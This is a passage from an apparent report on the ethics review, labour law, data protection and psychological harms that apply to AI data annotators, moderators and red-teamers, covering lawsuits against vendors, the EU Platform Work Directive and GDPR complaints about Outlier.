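| Ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Informed consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

The figures for the two conferences differ greatly, which the combined figures don't show. NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors in 2021, which may explain some of the difference, but the conferences may also have attracted different kinds of studies.

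Compared with the keyword search an earlier team had used, the model was better at recognising studies described in unexpected wording and less affected by errors in the extracted text. But McKee calls the analysis exploratory and gives no error rate. Spot checks removed a few papers that the model had wrongly included, but nobody measured how many it had missed. The model also counted annotators as participants, so some of the 838 papers may have had no human subjects under the Common Rule and therefore no review to report.

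More recent figures come from research on data visualisation, where studies often test how well people read a chart. Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, examined all 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the field's main conference, IEEE VIS. Of the 189 that involved people other than the authors, 26 (13.8%) reported both ethics approval (or an exemption) and informed consent. Only six also gave an approval number. The publisher requires authors to report a review and consent or explain their absence, so most of these papers broke its rules.

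Besançon and Isenberg stress that a study may have been reviewed even if the paper doesn't say so. Publishers and institutions investigated some of Besançon and Isenberg's own papers that lacked a statement about review, and cleared them. The researchers had either followed the relevant procedures without reporting them or worked where no such procedures existed. All of these counts therefore measure what researchers report. The true rate of review is probably higher, but nobody can calculate it from the papers.

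### What authors answer on conference checklists

NeurIPS asks authors two questions about the people involved in their research. The first covers the instructions and payment in "crowdsourcing and research with human subjects". The second asks whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The guidelines let each country and institution decide what needs approval, but set a pay standard of at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country.

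The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced a checklist in 2022, based on the one from NeurIPS. It lists annotators separately from human subjects but puts both under one heading with the same questions, including whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt. The wording allows authors to say that their annotators were not human subjects, but they still have to consider whether a board should decide that.

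In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had medical students and doctors check questions and facts that AI models had extracted from medical reviews. The researchers marked the IRB question as not applicable because the annotation was "innocuous". Their answer is probably right, since the annotators were assessing texts, but their reason is wrong. Harmless research on human subjects may be exempt, but it is still research on human subjects.

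Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, gave the same answer for a different reason. The two therapists who rated conversations between chatbots and simulated patients were coauthors. Kaushik and colleagues use this case in their symmetry argument, in which researchers who label their own data are not their own subjects. However, the paper also reports a blinded evaluation by an external clinician, which the checklist answer doesn't mention. The National Science Foundation, which has adopted the Common Rule, supported both this project and Jung and colleagues' project, so the rule would have mattered if any annotators had been human subjects.

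Other papers refer to local policy. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which tests AI models on moral judgment, states that institutional or local requirements did not call for formal review of anonymous crowdsourced annotation. Some boards would disagree if the workers gave their own moral views. *BRACE* (2025) describes its in-house annotation as "institutionally exempt". Neither paper identifies who made the decision. NeurIPS tells authors to leave details that would reveal their institution out of initial submissions, so reviewers would have difficulty checking such claims.

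A paper can answer "yes" on the checklist without a board having approved the work. *MemArena* (2026) answered yes and then explained that no review was sought for its three unpaid annotators, who labelled a chatbot's answers about fictional people. Counting yes answers as approvals would therefore overestimate how often review happens.

Researchers who skip review may still treat annotators well. For *MedFabric* (2026), the researchers paid three people with biomedical training $50 an hour. Before the work began, they held a call to explain its purpose and the planned publication, and asked for consent. They also discarded the identifying information they had collected during recruitment. A review board might have added little. But these specialists could talk to the researchers directly, which crowdworkers rarely can.

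In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that the ACL checklist, introduced in 2022, led to a substantial immediate improvement in what authors report about annotation. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at ACL conferences and related venues between 2018 and 2025. They then scored each task by the share of relevant details, such as recruitment, training and pay, that its paper reported. Scores were already rising before the checklist was introduced and continued to rise afterwards, but more slowly.

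The checklist may still have helped. The NeurIPS checklist had appeared a year earlier and may already have influenced the same authors, and the easiest improvements may have come first. The scores also concern how authors describe annotation in general, not whether they seek ethics review. Still, authors reported annotators' training for only 18.7% of tasks and released the instructions given to them for only 34.1%, so a checklist isn't enough to make reporting complete.

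### Ethics review inside companies

Some companies review their own research on people although the Common Rule doesn't require it. According to McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research set up an Ethics Review Program in 2013 and Google DeepMind set up an Institutional Review Committee in 2019. Published DeepMind studies have reported a favourable opinion from a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. After the emotional contagion dispute, Facebook introduced a review process, which its employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva described in a 2015 law review article. Managers looked at proposals first and passed sensitive ones to a group with members from several departments.

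Company reviewers can know things that a university board does not, such as how a new model tends to fail and what users have complained about. They may also see a project early enough to change it. But McKee says reviewers should be independent, with no part in the research and no financial interest in its results, and should include community representatives as well as scientists and people who know research ethics. A committee of employees who own company shares would have trouble meeting this standard. University boards have a milder version of the problem, because their institutions benefit from grants and publications.

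A university board also has legal powers that a company committee lacks. Under the Common Rule, university officials cannot approve a study that the IRB has rejected. A company's executives can overrule or abolish their own committee, unless the company has bound itself otherwise, and can decide which projects it reviews. If the committee reviews only work that staff describe as research, it may never review most preference labelling.

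Reviewers also need to hear from participants when something goes wrong. McKee notes that companies studying their newest models may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement lets participants report harm, its legal language may make them fear being sued or losing their pay. When annotators keep quiet for that reason, reviewers are left thinking the work is safer than it is.

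## Annotators as workers under labour and data protection law

An annotator on a commercial project may work without oversight from any ethics board. Any protection they have comes from labour law, most of which depends on whether they are an employee, and from data protection law, which in Europe applies either way.

### Employees and independent contractors

An employee works under an employer's direction for a wage, while an independent contractor runs a business, possibly alone, and sells a service to clients. Courts in most countries decide which category a worker belongs to by looking at how the person actually works, regardless of the label in the contract. A company that treats an employee as a contractor has misclassified that person.

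In the United States, federal law entitles most employees to at least $7.25 an hour, and to one and a half times their usual rate after 40 hours in a week. Employers normally have to pay for compulsory training. They must protect employees from serious workplace hazards and may not punish them for forming a union. These laws don't cover independent contractors, who mostly have to rely on their contracts. Contractors who jointly demand higher pay risk breaking antitrust law, which treats them as competing businesses.

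Suppose an annotator spends five hours one week on unpaid tests and instructions for a project, then five hours on tasks at $25 an hour. The annotator earns $125, or $12.50 for each hour spent. A contractor who agreed to these terms has no claim to more. An employee wouldn't necessarily have a federal minimum-wage claim either, because federal law generally averages pay over the week. California doesn't allow this averaging, so an employer there would owe at least another $84.50 for the five unpaid hours, at the state's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90. The vendor might still argue that the tests were part of applying for the job and weren't work.

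California also makes it harder to classify someone as a contractor. Under its "ABC test", the company has to prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and customarily runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A labelling vendor would struggle to prove the second condition, because labelling is its usual business. The state exempts some professionals, including practising lawyers, and applies an older, more flexible test to them. It is unclear whether a lawyer who writes rubrics for a chatbot is practising law.

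### From the AI developer to the annotator

Several companies can stand between an AI developer and the annotators who label its data. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, gets much of its data from annotators on its platform, Outlier. According to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by the Vienna privacy organisation noyb, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, and Scale AI's customers include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Some vendors also use staffing firms, which formally employ people but send them to work for someone else. Other vendors are outsourcing companies with their own offices and employees.

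Each company in this chain owes duties mainly to the parties it deals with directly. The developer owes the vendor the agreed price, and the vendor owes the developer usable labels and secrecy about the project. The platform owes annotators the pay it promised and, if they are its employees, the minimum wage, paid training and safe conditions that the law requires. If a staffing or outsourcing firm is the employer, it takes on these duties. The developer usually owes annotators nothing directly, and an annotator like Katya, who never learned who the client was, wouldn't know which developer to blame.

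A developer can become liable if a court finds that it is a joint employer, meaning that it shares control over the workers with the vendor. Setting annotators' hours or deciding whom the vendor should dismiss would be stronger evidence of control than the long instructions that developers help to write, because any customer may specify what it is buying.

The more companies there are between the developer and the annotator, the less of the developer's money may reach the annotator. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling toxic text, while the workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama also had to pay for managers and offices out of the difference. These annotators were employees, so employment status alone doesn't ensure good pay where the legal minimum is low. AlgorithmWatch's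 *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of underpayment and wage theft against outsourcing companies across the industry, and argues that large technology companies benefit from the arrangement.

Ownership can make the chain harder to follow. Meta is both a customer of Scale AI and its largest known shareholder, having bought 49% of the company in June 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). However, owning shares in a company doesn't make the shareholder an employer of its workers.

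### Lawsuits against vendors in the United States

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, brought the main American case against Scale AI in the San Francisco Superior Court. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleged that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and flexible schedules, then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay. Clarkson Law Firm, which represented a Scale AI worker in a class action, also alleges that the company required workers to train and learn about projects without pay, and that workers who objected were more likely to lose their positions. The suit sought unpaid wages, overtime and penalties under California's Labor Code.

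Scale AI agreed to settle McKinney's case for $12.5 million, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the employment law firm King & Siegel. The firm describes the case as a test of whether California's worker protections apply to AI data work as they do to other work. The settlement left that question open because no court had to decide whether the annotators were employees. The settlement may also do little to deter other vendors, since the sum is less than a thousandth of the $14.8 billion value of Meta's deal for a stake in Scale AI.

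Chloe Agape sued Scale AI and its contracting firm HireArt in the same court on 9 May 2025, alleging wage theft and other labour violations. Gazetteer SF reported that Agape started as a contractor in November 2023, moved to a full-time hourly job by March 2024 and became a salaried employee that June. According to the complaint, the work was similar in all three positions. If so, the tasks themselves don't seem to justify the change in status. Scale AI could still try to show that it controlled the work less closely at the start.

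On the day Agape sued, the federal Labor Department dropped an investigation into Scale AI that it had opened under President Biden, without clearing the company. That left enforcement largely to state agencies and to workers who can find a lawyer. Class actions matter because individual workers have little reason to sue over a few unpaid hours, but federal law generally lets companies block class actions with contracts that send each dispute to private arbitration.

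The law firm that sued Scale AI has filed a similar class action in California against Surge AI, a rival company. Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* reports that the complaint accuses Surge of tightly controlling how and when its contractors work and of not paying them for the extensive training and tests required before joining a project. Dzieza had found both problems throughout the industry two years earlier. Workers look less like independent businesses if a vendor decides when they work and makes them train first, which strengthens the legal case for paying them for the training.

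### Kenyan courts and data workers' organisations

Kenyan judges have been more willing to let workers sue the outsourcing company's customer as well as the company itself. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and alleged union-busting. Meta argued that it wasn't Motaung's employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In February 2023, the employment court refused to remove Meta from the case.

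More than 180 other moderators went to court after losing their jobs when Sama closed its moderation business. In June 2023, a judge provisionally treated Meta as their primary employer and Sama as its agent. The judge reasoned that the moderators did Meta's work with Meta's technology and had to meet its performance targets. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in September 2024, so both cases could proceed. These rulings dealt with whether Meta could be sued and what should happen in the meantime, but didn't settle what it owed.

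Content moderation closely resembles safety labelling, because both involve judging text or images by a company's rules. But the same reasoning might not apply to every AI developer. A developer whose own software assigns the tasks and measures the workers' accuracy would be in much the same position as Meta, while one that only buys finished labels would have a better defence.

Workers have also organised outside the courts. In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan annotators later set up the Data Labelers Association. Mechanical Turk workers have long used a site called Turkopticon to review the people who post tasks.

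An organisation of contractors can publicise low pay and help members avoid bad clients, but American law doesn't require a platform to bargain with it. Organising is also difficult when colleagues never meet and have signed confidentiality agreements. A strike in one city puts little pressure on a vendor that can find replacements in another country.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive makes it easier for people who work through platforms to claim employee status. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, whether in person or online, and it covers US-based platforms if people do the work in the EU. The directive could therefore apply to Outlier, but probably not to a small vendor whose managers assign every task by hand.

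Normally, someone who wants to be recognised as an employee has to prove it. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains that, under the directive, the law presumes an employment relationship once facts indicate control and direction. The platform then has to show that the person is self-employed. Authorities can also start this process themselves, which matters for workers who fear losing access to tasks.

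The directive leaves each country to decide which facts indicate control. An Outlier annotator might point to monitoring, account suspensions and bonuses for fast work as evidence of control. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab, a research programme on platform labour, studied Outlier for two years and disputes that its workers choose their own hours. "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," he told Reuters, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). The platform could reply that annotators may ignore any task and work for its competitors. A shortage of tasks is also weak evidence of control, since genuine freelancers run out of work too.

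Other parts of the directive protect people whether or not they are employees. They cover "algorithmic management", the use of software to assign work, evaluate it or make decisions about workers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers have the right to be informed about these systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. An annotator could therefore demand an explanation if software withheld payment for a batch of labels. A person must make any decision to close an account. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact one another privately, which would help annotators organise.

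The directive also restricts what platforms may do with workers' data. They may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or to infer their political opinions. The ban on inferring political opinions could affect reward models fitted to individual annotators, if a platform used them to assess workers and they revealed the workers' politics. Platforms also may not identify a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data, though they may check that a worker's face matches their own identity document.

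Subcontracting may weaken the presumption of employment, because someone who already has an employment contract with a subcontractor gains little from the presumption if that subcontractor doesn't pay. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, discuss this problem in German food delivery, where the Bundesrat, which represents the states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. The directive requires countries to give subcontracted workers equivalent protection but lets each country decide much of how to do so. An annotator hired through a chain of vendors could face the same problem.

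Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to incorporate the directive into national law. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by the countries Haász (2026) files the story under in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the 24 countries that had not acted by 1 December were debating legislation.

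The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. The European Commission can take the late countries to court, where they risk fines, but that doesn't compensate annotators in France or Germany. Annotators can still argue under existing national law that they are employees, but without the benefit of the directive's presumption.

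### The ILO's platform work convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against the treaty and the United Kingdom abstained. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling among the kinds of online work the treaty covers.

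The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to classify workers correctly, guided mainly by how they actually work and how platforms pay them. Unlike the EU directive, it does not presume that workers are employees. Some rights apply to employees and self-employed workers alike, including collective bargaining and a safe and healthy working environment. This would be a major change for self-employed annotators in countries that reserve those rights for employees.

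The treaty's protections for pay are weaker. Platforms must pay what they owe in full and on time, but the treaty guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Countries need only consider extending it to other workers. The treaty's wide scope therefore does little for a contractor whose agreed rate is low, although it would help one whose platform refused to pay for completed tasks. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work, and for a review if a platform withholds money or closes their account.

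Annotation vendors often operate across borders, and the treaty requires countries to apply it both to people who work in their territory and to platforms that operate there. Countries that permit intermediaries must also decide which duties fall on the platform and which on the intermediary. The treaty's definition of an intermediary covers firms between a platform and a worker. An AI developer that buys labels from the platform is a customer, and the purchase alone doesn't give it an employer's duties.

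The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It enters into force a year after the ILO registers the second ratification, so it could not bind any country before June 2027. Human Rights Watch adds that negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance. A country that ratifies the treaty may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where it faces serious special problems, as long as it consults employers and workers and explains its reasons.

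### The privacy complaints about Outlier

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives European annotators rights regardless of their employment status, because it protects anyone whose personal data a company processes. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of an individual Outlier worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Rijo reported the next day that no regulator had ruled on the allegations.

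The complaints allege that Outlier let outside companies track people while they worked. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a worker in the Dutch case recorded the computer's network traffic on 22 May 2026 and found connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that one firm's software logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny, summarising a Reuters report, writes that up to 19 trackers followed workers and that DiPLab could reconstruct a video of a whole work session from one of the resulting files.

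The complaints also allege that workers had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to a company called Persona, and that these identity checks were invasive and repeated without explanation. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. According to the complaints, four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. Companies normally have a month to respond to such a request.

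Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. These are plausible reasons for some monitoring, since a vendor that sells expert judgment needs to know that the expert did the work. They are less convincing as reasons to send data to social networks, if the trackers did so.

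Scale AI's notice for a separate screen-monitoring tool gives the company's "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the legal basis, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). This GDPR ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. The tool can capture the screen about once a minute on some projects. People may refuse the monitoring, but they then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single capture.

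These company rules show why consent is a weak safeguard in paid work. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse when refusing means losing income. The rules cover only one tool, so they don't prove noyb's claims about the trackers.

The GDPR might also cover the labels themselves. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data and that an examiner's comments relate to both the candidate and the examiner. An annotator who grades a chatbot's answers is much like the examiner. If the court's reasoning extends to annotation, a label stored with a worker's ID would be that worker's personal data, even when it records a judgment of accuracy. The GDPR would then cover more than the Common Rule does on a narrow reading of "about whom", and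 the worker could ask for a copy of the label.

Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single data protection authority takes the lead, and the authorities could reach different conclusions. They can order changes and impose fines, but they don't decide whether annotators are employees. Of the four countries where noyb complained, only Italy had put the Platform Work Directive into national law by the directive's deadline.

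### Comparing the rights of workers and research subjects

The table compares annotators' rights under US federal law. The last column applies to studies that are bound by the Common Rule and aren't exempt.

| Right | Employee | Independent contractor | Human subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Minimum wage and overtime | Whatever the contract promises | No right to be paid |
| Paid training | Usually | Only if the contract provides for it | None |
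| Independent review before the work starts | None | None | Approval by an IRB |
| Information about purpose and risks | Some safety information, but no general right to know the purpose | Whatever the contract provides for | An explanation of the purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks |
| Stopping | May resign, but loses future wages | May stop, but could lose payment or break the contract | May stop without penalty |
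| Safety | The employer must address serious hazards | Mostly contract and negligence law | The researchers must minimise risks |
| Compensation for injury | Usually state workers' compensation | Usually has to sue | Not guaranteed |
| Personal data | No general federal right to a copy | No general federal right to a copy | Confidentiality measures that the IRB reviews |
| Organising | Legal protection for unions | No protection under federal labour law | None |

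Research rules give annotators more protection than labour law before work begins, because an independent board reviews the task and annotators learn its purpose while they can still refuse. Once work has started, labour law protects them more if they are employees. They can join with colleagues to ask for better terms and claim unpaid wages, including by going to court themselves. The Common Rule gives research subjects no explicit right to sue, and OHRP's powers are mainly over the institution that ran the study.

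Labour law sets minimum pay because people who need work may accept too little. A review board instead worries that a large payment could persuade people to take risks they would otherwise refuse, so it may question a high rate, but it has no duty to correct a low one. For an annotator who compares harmless chatbot answers for a living, low pay is usually the more serious problem. The board's concern makes more sense for red-teaming, where a high rate could keep someone reading violent material after they wanted to stop.

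An annotator can have the rights of both an employee and a human subject. If a university employs someone to label text and also studies how that person's judgments change over the day, it would have to pay for the hours worked and let the annotator leave the study without losing the job. A contractor who does the same task for the same number of hours on an American company's product may have neither set of rights, only those in the contract.

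## Harms to annotators and which rules address them

Feedback work can harm annotators through what they read, watch or write, and through the terms of their work. Violent and sexual material can distress them, and playing an abuser or a romantic companion may trouble them in other ways. A vendor can leak their private data, a confidentiality agreement can discourage them from complaining, and they may later lose their jobs to the system they train. Most of the research concerns distress, and most of the people studied are content moderators, who decide which posts an online platform should remove.

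### Studies of content moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international entertainment company. On a ten-question scale of distress over the past week, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 34.6% in earlier surveys. Those surveys recruited anonymously online, where people traumatised by their jobs may have been more willing to respond. A third of the 160 moderators had scores associated with clinical depression.

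*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure, reporting that Spence and others found moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of 188 moderators. The 34.6% figure is more credible because it comes from Spence's own summary of the earlier research.

Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored about the same as people who saw it less often. Daily exposure was also associated with more secondary trauma, meaning trauma from other people's suffering. These comparisons adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the job. But moderators reported how often they saw content that they found distressing, so those who were already anxious may have reported more of it.

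The survey also had no comparison group of people in similar jobs without such content, so some of the distress may have had other causes. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Individual cases can still be severe. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, psychiatrists in Barcelona, describe a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

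### Red-teaming and role-play

A red-teamer helps write the harmful conversation, while a moderator only views what someone else has made. Pendse and colleagues think this active role carries its own risk of moral injury, which is guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest beliefs. They cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than others with similar exposure to violence.

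Red-teaming could plausibly cause short-term stress, even though red-teamers hurt nobody and know that they are talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew that she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The experiment provides little evidence about lasting injury, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on it.

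Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the short-term effect directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans look down on. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce prejudiced statements about people like them. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply, each by about one standard deviation. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might turn out badly.

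The researchers took their second and last set of measurements straight after the task, so the harm may have been brief. No participant reported lasting distress. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and some felt that they were protecting others from biased AI. The study had no control group, and the insults were aimed at the participants' own identity, which is unusual in commercial work. But the researchers had turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, so a less careful project might do more harm.

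The evidence on harms from longer role-play is mostly testimony. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who annotated pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second shift as the hidden human behind AI companions. Asia switched between personas to exchange sexual messages with strangers, and reports insomnia, PTSD and sexual difficulties. The two jobs overlapped, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to these problems. Asia also deceived real people, which red-teamers don't do.

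Employers may not notice psychological harm to annotators. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) consistently said that their organisations did not acknowledge the work's psychological toll, which was worst with images and video. One described managers gradually bringing in women to replace the men who tested AI-generated pornography.

### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, covers a wider range of annotators. The Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They distributed the survey through social media and worker networks between April and July 2025. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and earned a median of $15 an hour.

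Of those surveyed, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying said that opting out might leave them without tasks. Another worker, who has complex PTSD, kept quiet about the effects for fear of being fired. On mental health, 62% said their employer offered no support, 22% had access to online therapy, and 1% had a time limit on sensitive work.

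These percentages can't be generalized to all American annotators, because a union recruited the sample and workers with grievances had more reason to answer. The report also contains small inconsistencies, such as giving the share of independent contractors as both 19% and 23%. It is strongest as evidence that particular practices exist at large vendors, including consent forms that some workers felt unable to refuse. A review board would not accept consent given this way as voluntary.

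### Secrecy, personal data and replacement

Confidentiality agreements can make the other harms worse. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, one worker's agreement barred her from describing her job even to her psychotherapist. She reviewed graphic content every day but could say only that she worked for a call centre, and the counselling didn't help. Workers also told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that secrecy weakened their CVs. Most of those quoted in the report stayed anonymous to avoid retaliation.

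In many countries, a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop an employee from reporting a hazard to the authorities, but it may still deter reports, as McKee warns. A company has good reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but it can do so while letting workers tell a therapist that their work involves violent images.

Vendors also hold sensitive information about annotators, such as the identity documents and face videos at issue in noyb's complaints about Outlier. The complaints concern the collection and use of this data, not a leak, but a leak would be hard to repair because workers cannot change their faces.

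Job replacement differs from the other harms because it happens when the training succeeds. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed they were training their own replacement. One respondent had rated AI answers to tasks about rating AI. A worker at Mercor was teaching a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would. The survey measured beliefs, and nobody tracked whether respondents later lost work.

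### Claims of psychological injury

In January 2025, Scale AI contractors sued over some of these harms in *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a class action in federal court in northern California. They claimed depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury, according to National Law Review. Plaintiffs in cases against the company said they had to discuss suicide, poisoning and murder with a chatbot, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but told AFP that it always warns workers about such topics, lets them stop at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

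No court appears to have decided whether Scale AI caused these injuries. King & Siegel describe the suit over disturbing prompts as separate from the wage claims that the company settled. Moderators' cases have often ended without a ruling too. In August 2025, TikTok settled with Reece Young, whom its contractors had hired to review videos, and neither side disclosed the terms. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports the dismissal. But Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the job.

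A settlement can compensate a worker, but it does not set a clear standard of care for other companies. Causation is also hard to prove, because an annotator may have worked for several vendors and had earlier trauma, and the vendor usually holds the only full record of what the annotator saw.

### Annotators who see ordinary text

Most people who compare chatbot answers do very different work from moderators. Moderators may have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and make thousands in a shift. About a third of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's sample had seen child sexual abuse material. An annotator comparing explanations of why the sky is blue has no similar exposure. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a quarter of preference annotators suffer moderate to severe distress because of their work.

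Moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly were no worse off than those who saw it less often. By analogy, an annotator who occasionally meets an offensive answer probably faces little added risk on average. Safety labellers and red-teamers do work much closer to that of moderators, and Kim and colleagues' results show that text alone can upset people.

*Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as routine annotation becomes automated, the work left for people increasingly involves hate speech, trauma and simulated abuse. Some vendors also switch workers between projects at short notice, so someone hired to judge grammar could be judging threats a month later without having had a chance to consider the change.

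### What an IRB, a labour inspector and a data protection authority could do

One annotator might spend eight hours a day outlining wounds in crime-scene photographs, as labellers in Kenya told AFP they do. Another might take a three-hour unpaid qualification test and then get no work. A third might learn that a vendor has leaked a scan of their passport. The table assumes that the annotator falls within each authority's remit.

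| Case | IRB, if the annotator is a human subject | Labour inspector, if the annotator is an employee | Data protection authority, under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene photographs | Can require warnings, shorter sessions and a free exit, or reject the plan | Can order the employer to reduce the risk, if the law covers psychological harm | Can do little, unless the employer misuses health records |
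| Unpaid test | Can make researchers disclose the length and lack of pay | Can pursue wages, if the test counts as work | Can enforce access to the answers and scores |
| Leaked passport | Can question the collection beforehand and suspend the study afterwards | Can usually do nothing | Can investigate, order changes and fine the company |

An IRB would be the most useful authority in the first case because it can act before anyone sees a photograph. But if the researchers want only outlines of wounds, the data aren't about the annotator, so the Common Rule probably doesn't apply. Some teams seek review for such work anyway. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), annotators judged whom online texts attacked or supported, and the researchers obtained ethics approval because the texts might be toxic. The annotators signed consent forms and worked about 20 hours a week for eight weeks.

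A labour inspector's power over this case depends on the country. Employers in the European Union must assess risks to mental as well as physical health. The general safety duty in US federal law covers hazards likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", so it is poorly suited to dealing with intrusive memories.

In the second case, only the labour inspector, of the three, might get the annotator paid. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 53% of workers said they were paid nothing for tests. A data protection authority could help a rejected annotator in Europe obtain their test answers and any assessor's comments, since the court in *Nowak* treated a candidate's exam answers as personal data. Those records might show why the vendor never offered the annotator work.

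The data protection authority would mainly handle the third case. A company must generally report a breach to the authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also tell those affected if the risk is high. The authority can fine the company, but the annotator would normally have to seek compensation in court. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so American annotators rely mostly on state laws about data breaches. An IRB could help most before a breach, by asking whether the researchers needed a passport at all.

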